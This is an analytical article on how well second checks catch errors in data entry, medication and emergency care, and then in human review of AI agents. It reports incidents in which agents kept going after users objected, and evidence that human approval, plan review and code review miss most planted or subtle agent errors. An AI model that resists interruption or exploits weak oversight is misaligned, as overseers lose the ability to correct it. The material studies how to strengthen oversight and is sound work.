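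A checker who reads over finished work has to notice the errors in it. In re-performance, the checker does the task again and software can then find every difference between the two results, so an error is missed only if both results contain it.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to type up 30 sheets of research data in one of three ways. One group typed each sheet once. Another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper by eye (visual checking). A third typed it twice, and software flagged mismatches and impossible values for them to correct.

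Students who typed the data once left about 12 errors each, and those who also checked by eye left about 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who typed everything twice (double entry) left fewer than one error on average. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, which took only about a quarter longer.

In this experiment, the same student did both the original work and the check, so double entry's advantage came from the procedure rather than from a second person. Visual checking may have done poorly partly because people are bad at seeing their own mistakes.

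*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) removed that difficulty by having people check someone else's work. The researchers typed up 20 sheets with deliberate errors and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than checking by eye or reading the data aloud. Reading aloud alone was often much more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, so adding a second person could make the same method less accurate.

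When double-entry software showed a mismatch, some students made the two entries match each other but not the paper original, and sometimes introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person, who would have no earlier entry to defend.

Outside these experiments, the advantage looks smaller. In *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues combined results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. On average, 0.29% of data fields contained an error after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. These averages come from different projects with different staff and forms, so they don't isolate the effect of the entry method.

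The same review found a much higher error rate, 6.57%, when staff had to read medical records and pick out the data. Typing a form twice can't correct a wrong number already written on it. A research team with both kinds of error would probably gain more from improving how it reads the records than from typing the results twice.

#### When the source needs interpreting

When researchers combine the results of many clinical trials, guidelines often call for two people to extract the figures from each published paper separately. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, tested this practice with 99 postgraduate students in China. Most of the students extracted four numbers from each of 20 papers: the number of patients in each of two groups, and the number in each group who had a particular side effect. Then 43 pairs of students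 compared their figures by hand and discussed any differences until they agreed.

The share of wrong numbers fell from 35% to 22% after the students compared answers in pairs. If partners' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35), and pairs that always recognised the right answer when one partner had it would have got no more than 12% wrong. Either partners tended to misread the same passages, or some students argued their partner out of a correct figure. The published results don't show which happened more often.

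The comparison also helped with only one type of error. The share of papers with a wrong figure fell from 52% to 30%. But the share in which students matched figures to the wrong group rose from 10% to 13%, which could be chance. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the pairs concentrated on whether each number was correct and ignored which group it belonged to.

Two other trials compared double extraction with having a second person verify the first person's figures. Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006), in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*, found about 22% more errors with verification, which took 36% less time. The absolute gap was modest. Zhu and colleagues give the error rates as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with double extraction. They also cite a later trial by Li and colleagues, in which the rates were 16% and 15%. Double extraction took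 about an hour longer per paper in that trial, which is a lot of time for a reduction of one percentage point.

Redoing the work was therefore far better than reading it over when students copied data from a clear form, but only slightly better when people had to interpret a paper. The method of comparison also differed, with software finding the mismatches in the typing experiments and people finding them in Zhu's trial. Software can't flag an error that both people made, so an ambiguous source would remain a problem however carefully anyone compared the results.

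In a bank, the checker would type the amount and account number from the customer's instruction without seeing the maker's entry. That should catch most typing errors, but it would not have stopped the Revlon payment, because the approvers shared the maker's misunderstanding.

### Checking against a separate record

In bar-code scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and software compares both with the electronic order, so neither nurse's expectations can influence the comparison. ISMP considers this more reliable than a manual double check for confirming the right patient, drug and dose, but gives no detection rates for it. It says a second person at the bedside may be better for catching pump programming errors and tubes connected to the wrong line.

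A scan confirms only that the package was right when it was scanned. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* retells an anonymous nurse's unverified account of an error made after scanning. The nurse had to inject furosemide, which removes excess fluid, into a patient's vein and two units of insulin under the skin. She scanned the patient and both vials, and everything matched. She then drew each drug into the syringe meant for the other.

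A second nurse checked the patient, the order, the blood sugar and the label on the insulin vial, all of which were correct. The steps did not require anyone to check the furosemide syringe, which held a whole vial of insulin. The patient went to intensive care and recovered. A more attentive second nurse following the same steps would also have missed the error, because none of them involved checking what was in the syringes.

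The mistake can also happen before the scan. In August 2026, four patients at a hospital in Nashville received potassium phosphate instead of a local anaesthetic. According to Lean Blog, state investigators watched video of a pharmacy technician filling syringes with the wrong drug and labelling them as the anaesthetic. The pharmacy's system let technicians override scanning and type in the details. Once a syringe was mislabelled, a bedside scan would only have confirmed the label.

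One remedy is to do the second check as the drug is drawn from the vial. An Australian nurse quoted by Lean Blog described a procedure in which two nurses look at the vial and say the drug and dose aloud, then one draws it up while the other watches. They also label the syringe when preparing more than one drug. This would probably have prevented the insulin swap, but the nurse called it extremely time-consuming and said errors still happen.

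Reconciliation is the financial equivalent of scanning. But it usually happens after the transaction, so a bank can rely on it mainly for errors it can still reverse, such as the $81 trillion entry.

### Discussing the case

Doctors in emergency departments often treat patients without consulting a colleague. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of regular discussions between senior doctors in six French departments. In an earlier study by the same group, having more than one doctor involved was the only factor found to protect patients from harmful errors.

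Three times a day, a research technician brought doctors together in pairs. Each doctor described every patient in their care, covering the history, main findings, test results, treatment and plan, and then asked the colleague for comments. Each department did this for one ten-day period and worked as usual for another, in random order.

In an example from the trial's protocol, a doctor plans to admit a woman with chronic lung disease who is short of breath. The second doctor asks what the examination showed, learns that she has a temperature of 38.2 °C, and suggests antibiotics and a steroid. In another example, the second doctor hears a sensible plan for a man with a suspected kidney stone and moves on to the next patient.

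Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, summarise results for 1,680 patients, half from periods with cross-checking and half from periods without. There were 54 adverse events with cross-checking (6.4% of patients) and 90 without (10.7%). This is a 40% reduction (95% interval 12% to 59%), or one fewer event for every 24 patients cross-checked.

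Most of the improvement was in near misses, errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't, which fell by 47%. Serious preventable harm fell by 29%, but the interval runs from a 57% reduction to an 18% increase, so it is unclear from this trial whether cross-checking prevents serious harm.

This was a primed check by ISMP's definition, because the second doctor heard the diagnosis and plan before forming an opinion. The trial is good evidence that a second check can be useful without being independent. It doesn't show whether an independent check would work better, because no group of patients had a second doctor assess them from scratch. A fresh assessment might have caught more errors, but it would have taken much longer than a conversation.

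Priming probably matters less here because the emergency doctors asked an open question and expected advice, not just agreement. The colleague could therefore contribute knowledge that the first doctor lacked. Describing a case aloud may also have helped the first doctor notice a gap in the plan before the colleague said anything.

The trial has an advantage over the simulations because it measured errors in real care. The doctors who reviewed the patients' records didn't know which period each record came from. The researchers kept a technician in the department during both the ordinary and the cross-checking periods, so that doctors would feel observed throughout. But in the cross-checking periods the technician also made sure that the discussions took place. Without a technician, busy doctors might skip them, as nurses often skip the independent part of a double check.

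### Fewer checks in better places

ISMP argues that a few well-placed checks will be much more effective than many. It doesn't recommend independent double checks for all children or for all high-alert medicines, which are those most likely to cause serious harm if misused. Before a hospital requires a double check, ISMP wants it to decide which error the check should catch, whether another method would catch that error more reliably, and what other safeguards already cover it.

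Suppose the first nurse's work leaves 20 serious errors in 1,000 doses, 10 of them among the 100 riskiest doses. Checking every dose for 6.4 minutes takes 107 hours. If these hurried checks catch 10% of the errors, they stop two. If the ward instead checks only the 100 riskiest doses, spends twice as long on each and catches 40% of the errors there, it stops four in about 21 hours.

These detection rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If nurses checked the 100 doses no better than before, the hospital would still save a great deal of time, but they would stop one error instead of two. A targeted policy therefore improves detection only if the hospital knows where the dangerous errors are and the nurses use the time saved to check more carefully.

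No trial has compared a short list of required checks with a long one. The closest evidence is Westbrook's 2021 study, in which optional checks appeared to help, but this only weakly suggests that choosing where to check makes a difference.

A rule that requires a second check only for listed medicines also misses a listed medicine that is mistaken for one not on the list. In the insulin case, the hospital required a second nurse to check insulin, but the swap had put the insulin in a syringe that everyone believed contained furosemide, so the rule didn't prompt a check.

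Hospitals may find it easier to add checks than to remove them. ISMP warns that staff tend to think their own unit has exactly the right number of checks, and may resist losing one. It also criticises hospitals that respond to a serious error by adding a double check instead of changing the system that caused it. According to Lean Blog, after two wrong-side brain operations in 2007, Rhode Island Hospital required a second doctor to review the surgical site. A third wrong-side operation followed that November. This shows that the new rule had not removed the cause, though it doesn't show how many errors the rule prevented.

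### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks these features by how convincingly the comparisons show that they work, with the strongest evidence first. It also includes planted errors and reviewers with opposed interests, two features from earlier sections.

| Feature | Best comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work again, with software comparing results | Two randomised experiments on data entry | About 97% fewer errors left than with checking by eye | Little advantage when the source needs interpreting |
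| Structured discussion | Randomised trial in six emergency departments | Adverse events in 6.4% of patients, against 10.7% | Effect on serious harm unclear |
| Reviewers with opposed interests | Similar mortgages with and without review at one bank | Odds of default lower by almost 60% or more | No such benefit in Swiss small-business lending |
| Specific prompts | Simulation with ten nurses | 80% of wrong-patient errors caught, against 15% | Helps only with the errors named |
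| Planted errors | Laboratory searches by students | 75.6% of real targets found, against 68.0% | Helps only with the kinds planted |
| A separate record | Individual incidents and expert judgement | No detection rate | Misses errors made before or after the comparison |
| Fewer, targeted checks | Optional checks in one observational study | Fewer errors among doses that nurses chose to check | Careful nurses may have chosen to check more |

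The table ranks features by confidence in the evidence, not by the size of the benefit. Scanning ranks low because ISMP bases its preference for it on how it works, not on a measured comparison, but the reasoning is sound for errors that a label can reveal. A hospital would be unwise to replace its scanners with discussions on the basis of this ranking, because the two catch different errors. The emergency doctors' discussions, for example, would have been a poor way to find a mislabelled syringe.

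Double entry ranks first because two experiments agree and the effect is very large. The mortgage study used real loans and far more cases than any of the experiments, but the disappointing Swiss results make it less certain that another bank would see the same benefit. Structured discussion has been tested in only one trial, so a second trial with a smaller effect could easily lower its ranking.

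### Whether hospitals should end mandatory double checks

ISMP thinks a manual independent double check is worth the time if a hospital uses it selectively and carries it out properly. But in her 2026 article, Westbrook calls for an end to mandatory double-checking and wants nurses to decide when a dose needs a second person's check.

Much of Westbrook's argument is about the time that checks take. According to Lean Blog, her 2021 study found that a check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Westbrook estimates that one children's hospital, where nurses give more than 3,000 doses a day, spends about 300 nursing hours a day on second checks, which costs $4.5 million a year in salaries. Nurses also lose time looking for a colleague, who may have to interrupt other work, and patients wait longer for pain relief and antibiotics.

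She estimates that double-checking costs Australian hospitals around $5 million a day in total. That would take about 400 hospitals like the one she studied, each spending $4.5 million a year. The national figure may well be too high, since she describes double-checking as especially common in children's wards, intensive care and cancer care. The estimate for the single hospital is better supported. Its 300 hours a day is roughly the work of 40 nurses on eight-hour shifts.

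That time is justified only if the checks prevent enough harm. The required checks in Westbrook's observational study showed no clear benefit, but almost all were primed, so ISMP can reply that hospitals have rarely tried the independent checks it recommends. Westbrook answers that such checks aren't feasible on a busy ward.

Both could be right. Nurses who must double-check most of their doses may have no time to do it independently, but they might manage it if they had to check only a few. ISMP makes this argument when it blames many failed checks on lack of time. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that nurses do the checks independently on wards that require few of them. Habit or a crowded medication room could still prevent independent checks even if nurses had enough time.

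When checks are optional, a nurse who is unsure about a calculation can ask for one, and the 2021 study suggests that such requests may be useful. But a nurse who has picked up the wrong vial without noticing has no reason to ask. A required check can catch errors the first nurse hasn't noticed, provided the second nurse looks at the right thing.

In the 2026 trial, independent double checks helped experienced nurses but not those early in their careers, so the trial doesn't settle whether hospitals should require these checks or leave the choice to nurses. If the result holds up, requiring them would help early-career nurses least, though they may be the ones a hospital most wants to protect from mistakes. Leaving the choice to nurses would mean relying on the judgement of those same early-career staff, although they caught more errors alone than their experienced colleagues did.

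Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012) takes a position close to ISMP's. It classes double checks as a weak safeguard, only slightly better than the weakest, but still recommends independent ones for high-risk medicines. Based on a few studies, it estimates that double checks typically reduce medication errors by about 30%. It also advises hospitals to audit how often staff carry out the checks correctly.

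Despite their different headlines, ISMP and Westbrook both think that hospitals require too many double checks, that a check gives false reassurance when one nurse tells the other the answer, and that a second person should still check some doses. Both also value technology such as bar-code scanning. A hospital could act on these points immediately by dropping routine double checks of low-risk doses that scanning already covers.

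It is still disputed whether the hospital or the nurse at the bedside should choose which other doses get a second check. The British trial now being prepared may show whether wards can safely drop the blanket rule. Researchers would have to compare a short compulsory list directly with the nurse's own choice to find out whether the list is better.

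## Human review of AI agents: what has been measured

Software companies have to decide which of an AI agent's actions should need a second person's agreement, just as hospitals do with medicines. People review agents in several ways, and researchers have begun to measure how many errors some of these methods catch.

### Forms of review

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database. An employee could approve or refuse each command before it runs, approve a written plan and let the agent carry it out, or watch the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. The employee could also inspect the new database once the agent has finished, or check a random sample of the records a week later.

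In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers limit what an agent may do and settle the plan with it before it starts, as well as monitoring its work and reviewing the results.

A reviewer who approves only a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command the agent later runs, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. A database plan might sensibly include deleting the old records after copying them, but the agent could run that deletion on the wrong database. Approving a plan can also make people check less afterwards. According to *Waypoint* (2026), some developers assumed an agent had followed the approved plan and spent less effort reviewing its code.

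Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices the problem in time and the agent stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses a collection of incidents. In 54 of 60, the user could step in only late or not at all. In 42 incidents, a user recognised a problem but couldn't regain control, and in 25 of those the agent continued its mistake after the user objected. Something went wrong in every case, so the incidents can't show how often interruption works.

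In an experiment with 48 people, described in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.5%, probably because a mistake found early leaves less work to redo. Most participants (81%) preferred checking this way. These results don't show what share of errors people caught.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of approval prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

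These figures may make users look careless, but an approval rate isn't a detection rate. Most of an agent's commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer should approve those. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are bad, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. Then:

- share refused = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from zero to 100%. At that approval rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 commands. If those 30 were the only bad commands, users caught all of them. If 300 were bad and all 30 refusals fell on bad commands, users caught 10%. If only one was bad and users approved it, they caught none, and the 30 they refused were harmless commands they didn't want. However, if more than 3% of the commands were bad, users must have approved some of them.

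Claude Code's users refuse plans much more often, 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely, which is plausible. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may refuse a sound one because they prefer another approach. *Waypoint* reports that engineers using a different tool approved 82% of its plans, and adds that approval doesn't show how carefully they read them.

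People supervise an AI agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic found, in a study of Claude Code summarised by jc-aiwiki, that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the change may be people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Neither trend shows whether experienced users catch more errors.

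The approval rate also leaves out commands that users never saw. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

### A planted dangerous command

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%.

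The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, has also identified it as a core weakness of approval prompts. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole difference.

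The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might catch more bad commands in their own projects, where one could destroy their work. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, in which an AI model judges each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of them. The published totals give this breakdown:

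| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. A person reviewing after the automated check would therefore catch about 5% of the commands it missed, even if knowing about the first check didn't make them less careful. If the testers' misses had been independent of the automated check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the automated check missed were apparently harder than average for people too.

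Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most paying users from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in the result. The test also doesn't show how often the testers or the software would stop a harmless command. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and they may use manual approval for different work. The software may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

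### Checking an agent's finished work

People have caught a larger share of errors when they had several minutes to examine finished work, but those tasks are too different from approving a command to compare fairly.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the basic checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

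Participants nearly always did some checking, but often not the kind that could reveal the defect. In one task, code that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, and see that the balance wasn't zero.

In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They also fixed two defects without such evidence. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over code that was still faulty, they rated their confidence in it as 4 or 5 out of 5.

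As in the hospital studies, the type of error mattered a great deal. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Feedback or practice may have caused the improvement.

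An obvious failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that looks things up in a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

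In the second study, 12 people judged an agent's finished answers using three types of summary of what the agent had done. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each figure comes from only 23 judgements, and each type of summary was used with different questions, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

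The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and compared it with the agent's ordinary log, using another 12 participants. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants found an error, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but when they missed one, the new display made them more confident (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

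Reviewers may also judge work by who they think produced it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. AI models had written both, but after participants chose, the researchers told them that a person had written one. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, although most ignored the information. The experiment measured preference rather than detection rate, but it suggests that some reviewers trust AI too little. By contrast, research on automation bias has mostly found that people trust machines too much.

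### How much AI-written code people review

These detection rates apply only to work that somebody reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of the product) each engineer completed.

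The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

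An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, because a good change may not need one. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But nobody undoes a change because of a defect they haven't noticed, so this measure can't show whether reviewers were missing more defects. The cause seems to be the volume of work rather than special neglect of AI's code, since pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month.

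*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 61%. Of those reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers. About 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review, although some project owners may have read a change and accepted it without leaving a review.

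That 16% is less alarming when compared with the figure for human-written code. In projects that received both kinds, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, according to the published counts. But about a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written code.

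### Doctors given wrong AI advice

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI system is in much the same position as someone reviewing an agent's work. Several experiments have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

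*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. It tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

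The scores average all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 23 percentage points, roughly twice the average loss. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone before seeing the AI's answers and the sources it cited. They then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

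The 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong are the important ones for review. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may have persuaded them, but doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random.

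When an AI is rarely wrong, a low overall rate of harm can also hide how often reviewers follow its wrong advice. In a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 0.2% of observations. That is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, which may be the great majority. If the AI was wrong in 1% of observations, pathologists adopted its wrong answer, to the patient's detriment, in one in five of those.

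### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has begun a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. A physician then reviews decisions after they take effect until the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

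Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient. The later stages can reveal a pattern of errors, and may let a doctor correct a treatment that has already started. Acne creams are fairly safe to try this with, because most mistakes would do limited harm.

How much the early stages can establish depends on what share of the errors the physician catches. If the physician catches 70% of errors and finds none among the first 100 prescriptions, Utah can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 4% are wrong. Finding none among 500 would lower that limit to about 0.9%. If the physician catches only a third of the errors, both limits roughly double. The physician's corrections alone can't show what share is caught, because they don't include the errors the physician misses. To estimate it, the people running the pilot would need to plant some errors or have a second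 doctor assess some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. An AI agent isn't high-risk merely because it can act on its own, so the rule won't cover most programming agents.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

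The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

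The article requires two people to verify the match separately but doesn't specify whether the second may know what the first concluded. An organisation might therefore comply with a second check that is primed by the first person's conclusion. Even two independent checks could fail for the same reason if both people have to judge the same blurred picture.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

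## Whether the lessons carry over to AI agents

Nearly all the evidence on second checks comes from people checking other people's work. Someone who wants to apply it to AI agents has to argue roughly like this:

1. A second person catches only part of what the first party missed.
2. The main causes are dependence between the two checks, reduced effort and the rarity of errors.
3. The same causes are present when people review AI agents.
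4. Human approval alone will therefore miss many of an agent's errors.
5. The design features that raised detection elsewhere should raise it here too.

The fourth claim now has direct support. Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, which is poor detection regardless of the results from hospitals. The fifth claim depends more on the comparison with other fields, because researchers have tried few of the remedies on people who review agents. If these reviewers miss errors for different reasons than checkers in other fields, the same remedies may do nothing.

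### What the older evidence supports

The first premise is true on average but false for some kinds of error, such as the wrong vials in the Douglass trial, which every pair of nurses caught. An agent's errors probably also vary in how easy they are to catch. If an agent proposes to send an invoice to an address that differs from the one in the customer's file, a reviewer with the file open can see the mismatch, much as the nurses could see that a vial was wrong. An error in how believable code handles refunds is probably harder to catch, like the wrong dose in the trial.

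The second premise leaves out one cause of missed errors, which is that some work is hard to check. The senior auditors found only 39% of the planted errors even though there were three in a single paper, so rarity can't explain why they missed so many. The main reason is probably that audit work is hard to check. Difficulty probably also explains why the programmers failed to fix 61% of the silent defects in an agent's code, since two of their six tasks contained one. Planting more errors would do little to help a reviewer who doesn't know what correct work looks like.

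### Whether the same causes act on people who review agents

Some kinds of agent error are much rarer than others. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a 2026 experiment, a programming agent running GPT-5.5 failed 28% of a set of programming problems with its first drafts. Anyone reviewing code like that would see faults often. Commands that would wipe the wrong database are presumably much rarer, and the research on rare targets applies to those. One reviewer may face both kinds of error, and may miss a rare, dangerous one while busy correcting ordinary faults.

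Reduced effort probably takes a different form when people review AI agents. Someone answering an approval prompt often has no second human checker to rely on, so social loafing in the usual sense is less likely. Complacency is more likely, because people often use agents to free themselves for other work, and participants in the 1993 flight simulator experiment neglected reliable automation when they had other tasks to do.

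Dependence could be weaker between a person and an AI model than between two nurses, because the person and the model learn in different ways and so may find different errors hard to spot, as the doctors and nurses in Lausanne did. But the person and the agent both start from the same instruction. If an employee wrongly believes that a database is a spare copy and asks an agent to empty it, the agent will propose the command and the employee will approve it. The Revlon approvers shared a false belief in much the same way.

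Agents also routinely prime their reviewers, because they usually describe what they have done. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a test of AI code reviewers in which every model accepted a faulty condition in a task involving Selenium, a browser-control tool. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated that the condition worked as intended. The reviewers were AI models, so this isn't direct evidence about people. But a person who reads the same confident description before the code is in the same position as a nurse who hears "this is 5 units of insulin" before looking at the syringe.

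So the third premise holds for dangerous actions and busy reviewers, and only partly for ordinary faults.

### Volume, copies and testing

A nurse checks one dose in a few minutes, but a person reviewing an AI agent can receive the equivalent of several days' work at once. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

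These are test tasks with answers that software can check, and everyday work may be harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Even if Naam is right about task length, the volume of work can still overwhelm reviewers. At the software company described earlier, the number of code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

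The volume of work agents produce strengthens the fourth claim and weakens the fifth. Someone who spends an hour reviewing work that would take a person 27 hours has less than 4% of the time needed to do it. Re-performance was the best-supported remedy for copying errors, but no company will pay a person to redo everything an agent does, so only software or another agent could do it.

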